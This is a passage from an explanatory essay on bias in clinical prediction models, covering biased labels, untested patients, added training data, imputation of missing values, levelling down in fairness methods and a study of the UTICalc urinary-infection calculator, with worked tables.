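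The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and the training method stayed the same, so the original label caused most of the bias.

Choosing the least biased of these labels may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a method that does so using 1,024 patients, 3% of the data.

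### Patients whom nobody tests

Counting chronic illnesses is better than counting costs, but it still misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) studied what happens when researchers record untested patients as negative, a common practice in sepsis research. They call the problem "disparate censorship" when doctors test some groups less than others. One of their examples is heart disease, for which doctors have undertested and underdiagnosed women.

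Suppose men and women have the same symptoms and risk, but doctors are more likely to test the men. More of the men's illnesses then appear in the labels, so a model trained on those labels gives women lower scores. If doctors use the scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer women.

In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women have a condition, and the model mostly flags the kinds of patients whom doctors test.

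| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and tested | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged among the tested | 72 | 45 |
| Flagged among the untested | 4 | 10 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 76% | 55% |

Measured recall is the same because the labels leave out 20 ill men and 50 ill women. The true gap is 21 points.

Training only on tested patients avoids the false negatives, but the model may then work badly for everyone else. Chang and Wiens instead start with a model trained on tested patients and use it to estimate each untested patient's probability of being ill. They retrain on everyone, using those estimates as labels for the untested, and repeat until the results stabilize. A correction lowers the estimates for untested patients most where doctors test often, which offsets the advantage the labels give well-tested groups.

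In simulations and in a sepsis task based on MIMIC-III, this method reduced the difference between groups in how well the model ranked patients, without lowering its overall AUROC. The method assumes that, given the recorded characteristics, a patient's group affects testing but not illness. It also can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test, and the only remedy is to test a sample of them.

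### Causes in the training data

Some gaps do come from the model. A model trained on few patients from a group may learn patterns that don't hold for that group, and the obvious remedy is more data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested this remedy on intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. The researchers trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

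The effects varied widely. At one hospital, adding patients from any source raised accuracy for Black and White patients but lowered it almost every time for the "Other" group. On average, source hospitals with more patients from the target group were no better than others, and neither were those whose patients more closely resembled the patients in the test set.

The best predictor of success was whether the new data brought the share of patients flagged in a group closer to the group's actual prevalence. The team also tried recalibrating the models afterwards. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data.

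| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median source | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best source, recalibrated | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Median source, recalibrated | +1.5 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Worst source, recalibrated | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that careful data selection plus recalibration works best and also improves the worst-case results. The table supports the second claim only for White patients. Recalibration made the worst-case results worse for Black patients and the "Other" group, possibly because it used only 200 patients, few of whom would have come from the smaller groups.

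Chance probably explains some of the variation. At the hospital where the "Other" group did worse, that group made up about 5% of patients, or roughly 20 in each test set of 400. In a second experiment on MIMIC-IV, the largest drop for Black patients was 4.2 points, among urgent admissions. The data contained only 17 such admissions, so one changed prediction would move accuracy by nearly 6 points. Accuracy can rise while recall falls, so the study doesn't show whether more data would close a recall gap.

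Missing information can cause a gap too. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes three reasons why records have more blanks for some groups. Some people have less access to care. Guidelines may tell doctors to look for an illness mainly in the group that early research covered, such as men for heart disease. Doctors may order fewer tests for patients they don't expect to be ill.

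Most models need a value in every field, so developers fill the blanks, often with an average. Using a separate average for each group can be less accurate than using one average for everyone, even though it seems fairer. Suppose a blood marker averages 10 in both groups. Doctors test all 900 patients in group A but only 20 of the 100 in group B, choosing the sickest, whose average is 16. The other 80 average 8.5. Filling their blanks with group B's measured average gives them 16, while the average of all measured patients gives them 10.1, which is much closer to 8.5. Group B's own average would be the better choice if the two groups' true averages were far apart and doctors had chosen whom to test at random.

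Jeanselme and colleagues proved that the recorded data alone can't show which method of filling in missing values is better, because the answer depends on why the values are missing. In simulations and on MIMIC-III, the choice of method changed the gaps between groups even when overall performance was similar. They found that it can even reverse a gap, and they advise developers to compare results by group under several methods. A developer who tries only one could blame the model for a gap that comes from how the missing values were filled in.

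### Equal recall or a minimum standard

Even if a gap is real, the labels are sound and the model is at fault, equal recall may be the wrong goal. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that methods for equalising recall often work partly by making results worse for the better-served group, which they call "levelling down". These methods try to keep accuracy as high as possible, so they change predictions where doing so reduces accuracy least. The calibrated model from the start of this section shows how severe levelling down can be.

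| | Recall, A | Recall, B | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63% | 23% | 170 | 100 | 86.5% |
| Flag 260 more patients in B | 63% | 63% | 118 | 308 | 78.7% |
| Flag 127 fewer patients in A | 23% | 23% | 246 | 49 | 85.3% |

A method that equalises recall with the smallest loss of accuracy would select the last row. That row has 76 more missed cases in group A and no additional detected cases in group B.

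Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard examples about income and credit. Both toolkits narrowed the gaps by raising rates in one group and lowering them in the other. The researchers also cite a study of image recognition in which most methods lowered average recall in every group. If only the size of the gap were reported, all of these results would look like progress.

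One proposal is to require a minimum standard, such as a recall of at least 80% in every group, instead of equal results. A developer then improves results for any group below the minimum and has no reason to worsen them for the others.

One reply is that the levelling-down objection applies to how developers close gaps, not to measuring them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and consider equal recall a useful warning sign. Another reply is that a minimum standard permits large gaps, since a model with 80% recall in one group and 99% in another would pass an 80% minimum. Some losses are also unavoidable when places are limited, as in the lung-screening example, and the objection applies only to losses that help nobody.

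A minimum recall also doesn't solve the problem of case mix. Raising group B's recall to 60% would require flagging about 240 more patients at 20% risk, 192 of them wrongly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how being flagged affects patients.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, tried to measure this for UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. At a risk of 2% or more, it recommends collecting urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The 2022 version dropped race as an input and added fever duration and past infections. These changes significantly narrowed the recall gap between Black children and others. Among the 112 Black children, the new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 and withdrew it for 7. Among the 180 other children, it added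 8 and withdrew 35.

The team then estimated the value of each child's expected outcome, based on the costs of care. The average was 0.950 for both versions. The difference between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), and the team concluded that narrowing the recall gap had not made outcomes fairer. A non-significant result in 292 children is too weak to support that conclusion. The p-value is also hard to reconcile with the paper's margin of error, since the change was about three times its standard deviation. The study therefore does not show whether narrowing the recall gap helped Black children.
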